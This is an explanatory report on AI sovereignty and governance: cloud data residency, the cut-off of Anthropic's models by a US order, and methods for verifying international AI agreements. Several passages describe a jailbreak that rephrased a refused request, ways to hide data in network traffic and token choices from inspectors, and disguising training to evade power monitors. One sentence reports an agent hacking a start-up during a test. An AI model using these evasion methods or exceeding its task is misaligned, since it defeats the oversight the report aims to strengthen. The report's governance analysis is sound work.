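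Europol was an awkward choice to vet the requests, because the agreement also entitles it to receive leads from the programme. In March 2011 the body that supervised Europol's handling of personal data reported that the written requests had been too abstract to check properly, and that Europol had approved all of them. American officials had given some of the justification orally. In 2013 the press reported, based on Snowden's documents, that the NSA had also tapped Swift's network directly, and the European Parliament then called for the agreement to be suspended. The Commission found no proof of a breach and kept the agreement in force.

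The wall took more than two years to build and lasted only seven months. It ended because European governments gave access back, not because the United States broke through. They valued the alliance and wanted the intelligence themselves. Once the data had moved, the Treasury could no longer get European messages with a subpoena alone and had to bargain for them. The EU obtained exclusions, deletion dates and a right to review, none of which it had before 2006.

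A smaller client state would have less to bargain with. It might depend on the home state's government for access to chips and models as well as for intelligence. In a dispute over an AI deployment, an ally would probably first ask for access to logs, which resemble Swift's archives. Encryption would not necessarily protect the data, because a model needs readable text to answer a question, just as Swift decrypts some messages in its central systems to check them.

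### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

On 1 March 2026, early in the Iran war, Iranian drones damaged three AWS data centres. AWS said that drones "directly struck" two in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and that a nearby strike damaged infrastructure at a third, in Bahrain (Bloomberg, *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026). *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026) calls this the first publicly confirmed military attack on a very large cloud provider. Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility and said the sites supported the American military.

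AWS divides each region into availability zones, separate data centres that can take over from one another after a fire or power cut. The UAE region had three, and the strikes disabled two at once. Christian (2026) explains in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* that this made the usual recovery plans fail. Three large Emirati banks, two payment companies and the ride-hailing and delivery app Careem reported outages.

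AWS told customers to restore their systems from remote backups in other regions. Christian points out that many government agencies, banks and healthcare providers could not legally do so because data residency rules required them to keep their data inside the country. They had to wait while the local sites were down. The UAE's central bank soon issued short-term certificates allowing banks to move some data abroad, according to Semafor's *UAE banks move data abroad following Iran strikes* (2026), which reports that no other Gulf state had loosened its rules in this way. According to Unlock Blockchain, the central bank later let banks apply to keep recovery sites abroad, but it decided each case separately and did not permanently change the policy.

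In September AWS announced that it could not restore data held only in one of the UAE zones or only in the Bahrain region. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reports that the damage in Bahrain spanned several zones and exceeded what AWS had designed its services to withstand. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) quotes the company as saying that most customers had already resumed work in other regions, using backups or data that was still accessible. AWS did not say how many of the rest had lost data because residency rules stopped them from keeping a copy abroad.

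Abuwasel argues that such rules also made the buildings better targets, because they pushed government and commercial data into the same few places. That may be partly right, but companies in the Gulf would want nearby data centres anyway, since distance slows a service down, and Iran's stated grievance was about the American military. The stronger objection is that strict residency forbids keeping a copy of the data in an embassy abroad, as Estonia did. A government that fears both foreign courts and missiles could keep its main systems at home and an encrypted copy in a data embassy, provided the embassy is somewhere safer.

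Bahrain's 2018 law would not have helped a foreign government whose only copy of its data was in the AWS region there. Compensation is also unlikely. Abuwasel cites a 1923 arbitration over telegraph cables that the US Navy had cut during the Spanish-American War. The British company that owned them got nothing, because the tribunal treated the cutting as a legitimate act of war. Legal Theory Blog reproduces an abstract by the legal scholar Mando Rachovitsa, who also examines what states outside a data embassy agreement owe the data centre under diplomatic law and the laws of war. Even if those states owe it protection, a data embassy that rents space beside military customers would be in danger.

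### American chips in the Gulf

The United States has been trying to solve the opposite problem in the Gulf. As the home state, it wants to sell chips and AI services there without letting the host state or China obtain the technology.

Microsoft announced in April 2024 that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company whose chairman is the UAE's national security adviser. Despite its name, the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement backing the deal is a contract between the two companies, which they negotiated in consultation with the US and UAE governments. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters in May 2024 that the two states had no direct agreement on transferring sensitive technology. Microsoft could impose financial penalties on G42 and enforce them through arbitration in London, so it would not have to rely on Emirati courts.

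Smith also described a "vault within a vault" to protect model weights, a physically separate part of the data centre with tighter limits on who could enter. This is similar to Estonia's room in Luxembourg, except that the limits would rest on a company's contract and the host state would have made no public promise to stay out.

The governments became more directly involved in May 2025, when President Trump visited the region and announced an AI partnership with the UAE. Its main project is a campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. G42 is building the first large cluster there, Stargate UAE, which OpenAI and Oracle are to operate. In November 2025 the United States signed an AI partnership with Saudi Arabia, and the Commerce Department authorised G42 and the Saudi state-backed company Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell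 chips.

Those purchases changed who holds the hardware. At Stargate UAE, American companies are supposed to run the machines, so the host state would have to get past their staff or recruit one of them to gain access. Chips that G42 or Humain buys for itself are held by a company close to the host government. The United States then depends much more on reports and inspections to learn where the chips are and who is using them.

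Little is public about who may enter these sites or who audits them. The White House said in 2025 that the UAE had committed to strong protections against the diversion of American technology. The Commerce Department said its chip approvals depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", but the detailed terms do not seem to have been published. Applicants to a general American export programme for trusted foreign data centres, created in September 2024, must accept on-site reviews by US officials. That suggests what the department might demand, but it is not clear whether the Gulf companies accepted the same condition. Outsiders therefore cannot judge the inspections, whereas Britain's published reports on Huawei let them do so to some extent.

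The United States does have a strong means of enforcement, because it can refuse to license the next shipment of chips. Both Gulf governments therefore have a reason to prevent smuggling for as long as they want more chips. The threat of refusal protects model weights less well, because somebody could copy them once and use them for years on chips already in the country.

An agreement modelled on Estonia's could help by making the American-run halls inviolable, so that Emirati officials could enter only with permission or in an emergency. The UAE might reasonably want something in return, because its ministries would be sending requests into a building it could not inspect. International inspectors checking compliance with an AI treaty would also need a right of entry, which Estonia's agreement does not provide.

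## Can a government stop a deployment it cannot read?

The United States could slowly end an AI service in the Gulf by refusing to license the next shipment of chips, but an order to the model's developer can work much faster. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep foreigners away from its two newest models, and within hours the company had switched them off worldwide. Officials did not need to read any requests or enter a data centre.

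Encryption does not prevent the home state from cutting off a deployment. A client state can keep using AI after a cut-off only if it already has what it needs, above all a copy of a model's weights and machines to run the model on. The home state has strong reasons not to give the client state a copy of the best models.

### The order to Anthropic

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners who defend computer systems. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order barred every foreign national from both models, including those in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality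 in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone but kept its other models running.

The order came after researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, Fable 5 refused to review some flawed code for security problems but cooperated when the researchers asked it to "fix this code". In one case the model also wrote a demonstration of how to exploit a flaw.

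David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, defended the order, saying officials had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model and had used export controls as a last resort when the company refused (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026).

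Anthropic disputes this account. According to CEPA, the company says that officials gave it a 90-minute ultimatum and no technical details. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all eight other models tested could produce the same demonstration, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an interest in the result. If the results are right, the order kept foreigners from an ability they could get by downloading a Chinese model. Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it wants a transparent process set out in law.

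On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again, but reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, though he said he could reimpose them. Fable 5 returned for general use the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026).

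Foreign politicians were more concerned about the cut-off than about the flaw. The British MP Al Carns complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5 (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, said that others can unplug infrastructure they control. The European Commission warned that such measures must "not be discriminatory", according to The Decoder.

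Foreign users may have benefited from the order's broad effect. Rozenshtein thought the government wanted a quick settlement because a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry, and American customers had lost the models too. The next order could be more selective. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to identify which users are foreign nationals. A supplier with such records could cut off foreigners without affecting Americans. A separate deployment built for one foreign government would be even easier to single out.

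### Is answering a question an export?

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security notes that the department had often sent such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Kessler told Congress that, unlike licence applications, the letters do not require review by other departments.

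Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds in the letter. One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation against supplying military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The regulation is a poor basis for barring a hospital in Manchester from using these models, although the firm accepts that foreign military intelligence might well want them.

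A harder question is whether Anthropic exports anything when it answers a foreigner's request. The department had said in three advisory opinions since 2009 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many members thought the existing law did not cover it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that users never receive the model's weights or code, so the company has released no technology to them.

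The department could reply that users can extract a model's abilities by distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers, as Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing. But the export rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exclude compiled programs, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from them. By the same logic, the possibility of distillation should not make every answer an export.

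This is a strong legal objection, but it would not have helped a ministry that needed the model that weekend, because Anthropic obeyed the same evening. The 2018 law also exempts export-control decisions from most of the usual procedures for challenging a federal agency in court, so a customer has to argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the constitution. An American customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, and the government lifted the controls a week later.

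Moving the weights to the host state would protect the ministry in practice but weaken its legal position. Rozenshtein calls weights the "cleanest fit" for export controls, because they are the technology itself. The Trump administration dropped a Biden-era rule that would have controlled them generally, but it could still restrict one company's weights by letter.

### The prosecutor's mailbox

Sanctions are a second legal means of cutting off service. An export control restricts what a company may supply, while sanctions can forbid Americans to provide almost any service to a named person. In February 2025, President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC). *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC*, published by the news site Justice Info, explains that Americans who give a sanctioned person technological services risk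 up to twenty years in prison. That May, an Associated Press article carried by PBS News reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider.

Microsoft said that it had been in contact with the court "throughout the process that resulted in the disconnection" of the official, and that it had never suspended its services to the ICC. Both can be true, since the court could lose one account and keep its contract. It is less clear who decided to disconnect the official. Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence* reports that Microsoft later apologised to a British parliamentary committee for an inaccuracy in its evidence about the case, but maintains that the court decided which users had access. If so, the threat of penalties was enough to make the court disconnect its own official.

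On 31 October 2025 the court confirmed that it was replacing Microsoft's office software with OpenDesk, an open-source package from a company owned by the German state. The court was still using Microsoft products in 2026, and its prosecutors also manage evidence with software from American companies in Chicago and Boston. The Trump administration has considered sanctions on the whole court, which would affect all of this American software at once.

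Sanctions can also cut off a country's private users. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela in October 2019 because of a US executive order. Adobe restored them after the US government gave it a licence.

### Secrecy without continuity

In the three-state case, protected hardware could hide every request from the American cloud company, but the ministries would still lose the service if the company stopped running the machines. The Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) records that Hugh Milward, a Microsoft executive, assured British MPs in February 2026 that the company's data centres in Britain were "not on wheels", but a service can be cut off without moving the data centres. The French council likewise warns that hosting American services in France would not prevent a cut-off, though it might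 give France some bargaining power.

Measures that protect secrecy can create new ways to stop a service. If the model company's key server withholds the key to the weights, or the checking service rejects the chips' attestation reports, a properly designed system will not start. The ministry could run its own checking service, but the model company has good reason to keep control of the key server.

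### Where the ministries' service could break

Access to the model is the quickest thing to cut. If the ministries use the model over the internet, the supplier can close their accounts in hours. If the weights are already in the host state, the service might keep running until a machine restarts and the key server does not release the key again.

Software licences may last somewhat longer. Azure Local, which runs Microsoft's cloud software on a customer's own machines, must normally contact Microsoft at least every 30 days. According to Microsoft's documentation, existing virtual machines keep running after that, but the customer cannot create new ones. The digital certificates that secure connections also expire. Since March 2026, ordinary web browsers have accepted new certificates only if they last no more than 200 days, so a ministry needs to use a non-American issuer or run its own.

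Losing security updates does damage more slowly. Nothing changes on the first day, but attackers often start exploiting a newly published flaw within days. An isolated deployment is harder to attack than one connected to the internet.

Meta's 2024 paper on training its Llama 3 model gives an idea of how many spare chips a deployment needs. Over 54 days on 16,384 GPUs, Meta recorded 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs and 72 from faults in their memory, or about nine faults a year for every 100 GPUs. Many faults do not require a new chip, and answering requests is usually less demanding than training, so a ministry with 100 GPUs and 20 spares could probably run for more than two years. Power supplies, cooling and network equipment could fail sooner.

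American lawmakers have also proposed controls that apply to chips after export. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would require advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location. In one method, a trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with its built-in key and sends it back. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply takes ten milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,000 kilometres of cable away, because the signal has to go there and back. In December 2025 NVIDIA confirmed it had developed optional software that could estimate a chip's location in a similar way.

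A location check only provides information, but it could stop a deployment if the chip also needed a regularly renewed permit to work. HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong* describes an academic proposal to use physical control over hardware to stop a dangerous AI. NVIDIA has said its chips have no kill switch and should not have one, because hackers and hostile states could exploit it. For now, the ministries have more to fear from a lost account or a withheld key. They should still examine each update to a chip's built-in code, since an update could add a permit requirement.

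### How long each remedy would last

The estimates below are rough. They assume that the client state already has trained staff and enough chips, and that the home state has blocked all further help from its companies.

| Preparation before the cut-off | How long service might last | What declines or fails first |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's promise to go to court | Hours, unless a judge suspends the order | Access to the model |
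| Software that must contact its supplier | About a month at full function | The ability to change or expand the service |
| Source code in escrow | Several years, if the current version runs until engineers can rebuild it | The speed of security fixes |
| Closed weights on a disconnected system | Two years or more | The model's quality compared with newer ones |
| Open weights on the state's own machines | Several years, with enough spare chips | The supply of chips |

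**Promises to litigate.** In April 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, promised that the company would "promptly and vigorously contest" any order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe, Fortune reports. The promise has some value, because Microsoft has sued the US government before and a judge can suspend an order while a case continues. But judges may defer to the government on national security, as they did in TikTok's case, and a company that loses has to comply. In June a well-funded supplier that strongly disagreed with its order still switched the models off before any court challenge.

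Under source code escrow, an independent party keeps a copy of the software and releases it if an agreed event occurs. These contracts often cover the supplier's bankruptcy, so the client state would have to add export orders or sanctions. The copy must also be outside the supplier's home state before the order arrives. For an AI service, it must include the weights and the tools to build the serving software, or the ministry would receive code it could not use. Britain's Huawei inspectors needed years to match a few products to their source code, so the client state should practise rebuilding the service in advance. Delos would need the same practice to benefit from its right to use Microsoft's code.

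**Disconnected operation.** Google's cloud for customers' own data centres can run Gemini, and one version needs no connection to Google or the internet. Microsoft also offers a disconnected version of Azure Local. A cloud service can therefore run without constant contact with its maker, though staff still have to bring in updates by hand. A ministry should ask what happens when a licence or certificate expires and no replacement comes. The model itself doesn't degrade over time. It would lack information about events after its training, but officials could still give it new documents to translate or summarise.

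A state that has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it without a key or permission from the developer. Programmers around the world would also keep fixing the public software that runs it. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor quoted by Nolan, favours smaller, more efficient European models and doubts that closing a gap of a few percentage points would justify the cost of an all-out race. Her view is reasonable for translation and drafting, but less convincing for cyber defence, where a slightly better model may find a flaw first. The ministry would also have to provide its own safeguards and check the model for tampering.

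Chinese models are beyond the reach of American export controls, as CEPA points out, but they are still subject to Chinese ones. In 2020, while the United States was trying to force a sale of TikTok, China added personalised recommendation technology to its list of restricted exports. It could restrict the publication of model weights in the same way. The client state would keep the models it had already downloaded but might get no new ones, so it should save copies of several models from different countries.

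### Why the home state would refuse

A copy of a closed model would be the most valuable insurance but also the hardest to get. At one byte per weight, a model with two trillion weights takes up two terabytes and fits on an ordinary disk. The home state can demand that the client state delete its copy, but it cannot confirm that no other copy exists. If the client state changes sides or a thief steals the copy, the home state permanently loses control of the model.

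Anthropic would lose much of its control over Fable 5 if it exported the weights. The model is protected partly by classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Anyone running the model on their own machines could switch these off and retrain the model to refuse less. Since Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, exporting the weights of Fable 5, the safer version, would come close to exporting the unrestricted Mythos 5. In June, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. It could install such a fix on its own service, but it could not force a disconnected ministry to do so.

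Governments may also need to stop a model that behaves dangerously. In July 2026 two members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act after an OpenAI agent hacked a start-up during a test, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). A month earlier, Lieu and three colleagues had asked Lutnick to justify the order to Anthropic. In their letter, Members of Congress' *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked what evidence and criteria the department had used. The two positions are consistent, since a government can have the power to stop dangerous models and still have to justify using it.

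A time-limited key might partly satisfy both states. The model company could place encrypted weights in the client state and issue a new key every month that works for twelve months on approved hardware. After a cut-off, the ministries would have at least eleven months to find a replacement, and the home state would know that the model would eventually stop. The hardware would need a reliable clock. It would have to resist tampering by a state with plenty of time to open it, which current processors cannot do. The home state would also have to give up its power to stop that copy immediately.

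It would more likely accept this for an older model. The June order left Claude Opus 4.8 available to foreigners, so the US government evidently considered that model less dangerous in their hands. A client state could rent the newest model for daily work and keep an older one, or an open-weight model, ready on its own machines. After a cut-off, officials would get somewhat worse output but could continue working the same day if they had regularly practised switching over.

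## How could states check AI rules without seeing each other's secrets?

A home state would have less reason to cut off a foreign deployment if it could check how the client state was using it. Rival states need similar checks on a larger scale. If the United States and China agreed to test powerful models before releasing them widely, each would want evidence that the other was running the tests.

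Three research teams have designed such checks in detail. Inspectors could start counting chips and guarding buildings almost immediately, but to learn what the chips are computing, they would need equipment that exists only as plans and small prototypes. The best of the teams' designs keep a sealed record of everything a data centre does and re-run random pieces of the work in a building that both states guard. None of the designs would reveal chips that a state had successfully hidden.

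### What an inspector learns beside a server

An inspector can't tell by looking at a running AI server whether it is answering schoolchildren's questions or training a new model. She could find out by copying the weights, the code and the data passing through it, but no state would let a rival's inspector do this, because the rival would then have a working copy of the model and could read its users' requests.

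Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from RAND, divide the inspector's task into four questions:

- Did the declared work happen as the operator described it?
- Does that work obey the rules?
- Did the declared data centres do anything else?
- Does the state have other large groups of chips that it has not declared?

A state that wants to cheat will exploit the question that inspectors are least able to answer, so flawless records from every known data centre are of little use if the state can train its model in a secret one. The RAND team considers only activities that occupy thousands of advanced chips for months, because checks on smaller activities would have to be more precise and would intrude on many more computer owners.

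### Starting with cameras and cables

Scher and Thiergart wrote *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. They assume that the cheats would be well-funded governments. They judge that most of the methods they survey need years of research, but argue that states in a hurry could often use physical access instead.

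For example, once chips can protect their signing keys, a state could locate them using checks like those proposed for exported American chips. Until then, inspectors could visit each data centre, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) also rates on-site inspection as usable now, but warns that it is labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

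States can also use physical access to limit what chips do, without anyone reading their code. When thousands of chips train a model together, they constantly exchange large files of corrections to the weights, while a chip answering a question sends out only a little text. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast cables inside each group and very slow ones leading out. The groups could still serve users but could not efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would need to check only the cables, and Scher and Thiergart think small changes to existing equipment would be enough.

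This method is attractive because it reveals almost nothing about the work. However, researchers are learning to train models across distant data centres with much less communication, so a communication limit that blocks training today may not block it in a few years. Even under the limit, a group of 128 chips could adapt an existing model to a forbidden use.

The inspected state would also worry about visitors, since cheap devices have already extracted signing keys from servers. Baker and colleagues point to nuclear arms control, where representatives of the inspected country accompany the inspectors at all times.

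### Six sources of evidence

The RAND team groups the possible methods into six layers. In principle, inspectors could answer all four questions with any one layer, so if an agreement used more than one, a state would have to defeat several independent systems.

| Layer | What inspectors would get | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of the code, data and model behind each job | Existing chips may have flaws that nobody can repair |
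| Network taps | Samples of the data moving between machines | The most thorough taps require redesigned equipment close to the chips |
| Analogue sensors | Power use and other physical measurements | Measurements are imprecise, and inspectors must also re-run declared work |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from employees who know of a breach | A state can involve only a few loyal people |
| Interviews | Inconsistent or revealing answers | Some people lie well |
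| National intelligence | Information from spies, hacking and intercepted messages | Other countries cannot easily check it |

Security features in the chips would give the clearest view, because the chip that did the work would also sign the record of it. They also have the most serious problem, because the inspecting state would be relying on complicated chips that its rival might have designed, made or tampered with. Such hardware also has known weaknesses. The RAND team calculates that replacing four million flawed Nvidia H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

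Taps and sensors avoid this because they are separate devices. States could add them to existing data centres and choose simple designs that both sides can take apart and examine. But covering every chip could require making and installing millions of devices.

Methods that rely on people could start soonest. Under an agreement, employees could regularly meet inspectors in private, receive rewards for reporting a breach, and see some of what their employer had declared. Large AI projects have many potential witnesses. OpenAI credited 287 people for GPT-4, Meta 529 for Llama 3, and Google 1,254 for Gemini. But far fewer people might need to know about a violation, and that number will probably shrink as AI takes over more of the engineering.

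Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually build all six layers, but that a determined state could probably get round the technical ones until research advances considerably. The unsolved problems they list include proving that a cluster ran only its declared work, detecting false training records and making server cases that nobody can open unnoticed. Few people were working on these problems in early 2025. One of the few funding programmes they cite awarded $4.1 million in 2024 for security devices attached to AI chips.

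### Sealed records and a shared data centre

*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes a way to record what a data centre does without showing the record to the other state. The method uses cryptographic commitments, which are fingerprints like those in remote attestation, but of the data passing through the data centre. The fingerprints reveal nothing useful about the data, but if the owner later produces the data, anyone can use them to confirm that it is the original.

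Suppose that state A wants to check a data centre in state B.

1. Devices on B's network cables calculate fingerprints of the traffic and send only the fingerprints to A.
2. B stores the full data itself.
3. Later, A chooses some fingerprints at random, and B brings the matching data to a data centre that both states guard.
4. Computers there confirm that the data matches the fingerprints and then run the agreed tests.
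5. Only a brief result leaves the building, such as "pass" or "fail".

The chips' existing confidential-computing features, rather than the network devices, could produce the fingerprints. Harack and colleagues suggest using both methods in parallel, so that a flaw in one would not ruin the whole system.

The RAND and Machine Intelligence Research Institute reports both add a test in which the shared data centre re-runs part of the recorded work. If B says its chips spent a week training a medical model, the centre can start from a saved version of that model, repeat a short stretch of training with the recorded data and compare the results. This makes it harder for B to submit records of harmless work that never took place.

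Both governments have to trust the shared building. Scher and Thiergart call computing infrastructure that both sides trust "a tall order". Baker and colleagues would let the inspecting state supply and operate the computers, so that the inspected state could not rig the tests. The inspected state would control the outer room, block radio signals and check everything people took out. Britain's Huawei centre was simpler, since only Huawei had secrets to protect there and the British inspectors could read its code.

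Harack and colleagues are more optimistic. They consider rules on data-centre computing unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. They think states might design, build and install devices outside the chips in as little as several months. That seems too hopeful for the network devices, since they also say the cost and time of installing these at scale are unknown.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, June 2026) proposes placing the recording device where the data centre's network meets the outside world. Each state supplies some of the device's processors and does not have to trust the other's. Pieces of glass split the light in the fibre-optic cables, so each side gets a copy of what the other's processors send. The inspected state can therefore confirm that only fingerprints are being sent to the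 inspectors.

The device also has to stop the operator from smuggling out the results of secret work. An operator could hide a message in unused parts of a data packet or in tiny delays between packets, so the device overwrites the unused parts and releases packets on a fixed schedule. When the device needs a random number, each state commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two so that neither state can choose the outcome.

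Nobody has built the full device. Cankaya and colleagues ran a software simulation at about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second. They expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

The largest remaining leak is in the model's answers. A model usually has several acceptable next words, and an operator could use the choice among them as a code. Even if inspectors re-run the model to check its answers, about a tenth of a bit per token could escape, by one estimate. A data centre with 200,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could then leak 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is a worst case in which the operator controls every answer, but it shows why inspectors need to be able to reproduce answers exactly.

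The design would also weaken a protection that the ministries in the three-state case might already have, which is that the operator erases each request after answering it. The operator would have to keep the requests, and any keys needed to decrypt them, for as long as it might have to prove compliance. A court could then order it to hand over years of a ministry's questions that it would otherwise have erased. The client state could hold the keys itself, but the inspectors would then need its cooperation for every check.

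### A safety test with secrets on both sides

One part of this system has been tried in practice. Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran confidential safety evaluations in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. The pilot used confidential-computing features that AI chips already have.

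In an evaluation of this kind, the developer supplies an encrypted model and the tester supplies encrypted questions. Both read the test program first, and the hardware is designed to release the data only to that program. The tester does not receive the weights, and the developer does not see the questions, so the developer cannot train the model to answer them. Limiting the output to a score or a "pass" also leaves little room to smuggle out other information.

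The pilot is useful evidence that a government can test a company's model without taking a copy, but weak evidence that rival states could do the same, because the participants were cooperating and had no obvious reason to open the server and attack the chips. Inspectors would also have to show that the model they tested was the one in public use. Scher and Thiergart propose comparing the code and weights in the protected area during the test with those running in the deployment.

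### How many samples would be enough?

Re-running everything would require a second data centre as large as the first. Random samples are much cheaper. Suppose that a fraction *f* of the recorded pieces of work break a rule. A piece chosen at random obeys the rule with probability 1 − *f*. If inspectors choose *m* pieces, the probability that all of them obey the rule is (1 − *f*)^*m*. The chance of catching at least one violation is therefore:

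1 − (1 − *f*)^*m*

If 1 per cent of the pieces break the rule and inspectors re-run 300 pieces, they have about a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one violation (1 − 0.99^300).

The number of pieces inspectors need to repeat does not depend on the total amount of work. If a data centre ran 10,000 chips for 90 days and divided its records into pieces of one chip-hour each, it would have 21.6 million pieces. One per cent of them would be equivalent to 100 chips breaking the rule for the whole period. Inspectors would still need to repeat only 300 chip-hours of work.

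Rarer violations take more checks to detect. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if 0.1 per cent of records are false, 3,200 checks would give a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding a single forbidden conversation among ten million, inspectors would have to examine 9.5 million. Sampling therefore works well for enforcing a limit on large training runs, but it is a poor way to prove that no official has ever asked a model about nerve agents.

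The calculation assumes that samples are random, re-running work reproduces the original result, the records are complete and the state has no hidden chips. A cheating state would try to break the weakest assumption.

The random choice of samples is the easiest part to protect. The inspected state must hand over its fingerprints before anyone chooses the samples, since otherwise it could prepare clean records for those samples alone. The two states can choose them with the same kind of joint random number that the network device uses.

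Exact reproduction is harder, because the rounding differences that complicate repeated training also affect answers. A different chip or a different grouping of users' requests can change a word. Cankaya and colleagues cite recent work in which the same hardware, software and grouping gave identical answers. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has published software that does this for a leading model, supposedly with little loss of speed. Operators would have to record the hardware, software and grouping used.

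Imperfect tests make the checks less reliable. If re-running exposed only half of the pieces that broke the rule, the 300 checks would catch a violator about 78 per cent of the time instead of 95. If the test also wrongly rejected 1 per cent of honest pieces, inspectors would expect three false alarms in every 300. They would need an agreed way to investigate these alarms without accusing the other government of cheating.

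### Work that nobody recorded

A state could leave forbidden work out of its records. To catch this, inspectors can measure how heavily the chips are being used and check whether the declared jobs account for all of it. An electricity sensor outside the chip is useful because the operator cannot change its readings with software.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, attached a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200. Their program separated training from answering questions and from non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy. It was especially good at recognising when training updates the model's weights. They then disguised training as question-answering in four ways, and tested each disguise on a version of the program prepared only for other disguises. In three of the four cases, it caught at least 99 per cent of the disguised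 training.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tried to detect training from measurements that chips report about themselves, which can be collected with no added overhead. Accuracy reached 98 per cent across nine types of GPU but dropped to 43 per cent against one method of disguising the training. An operator might also falsify these reports, so they suit a company checking its own customers better than a government checking a rival.

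Both methods look for signs of training. Kimpson (2026), *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded the electrical pattern of permitted work on an H200 chip and flagged anything that didn't match. This caught all 188 periods of training hidden among ordinary requests, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted activity, most of it idle time. That is an excellent result for one chip, but the same rate across 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour.

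The method also depends on an honest recording of permitted work. When Kimpson added 18 short samples of training to the 340 that set the alarm threshold, the system stopped detecting the best-hidden training and gave no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors would have to supervise the recording and regularly test the alarm by running training themselves. The experiment used a very small model and an operator who did not adapt to the detector, so its success may not carry over to a large data centre.

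A power meter is much worse at showing how much hidden work took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) explain in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that the energy a calculation needs depends on the numbers in it. A cheat can run the declared job with numbers that need little energy and use the energy saved for secret work. In their tests on Nvidia A100s, a machine could hide calculations equal to roughly two-fifths of its capacity while using no more energy than a machine doing only the declared work might. Re-running the declared work could considerably reduce the amount that can be hidden, but inspectors would also need to know the chip's clock speed, which they have no practical way to observe yet.

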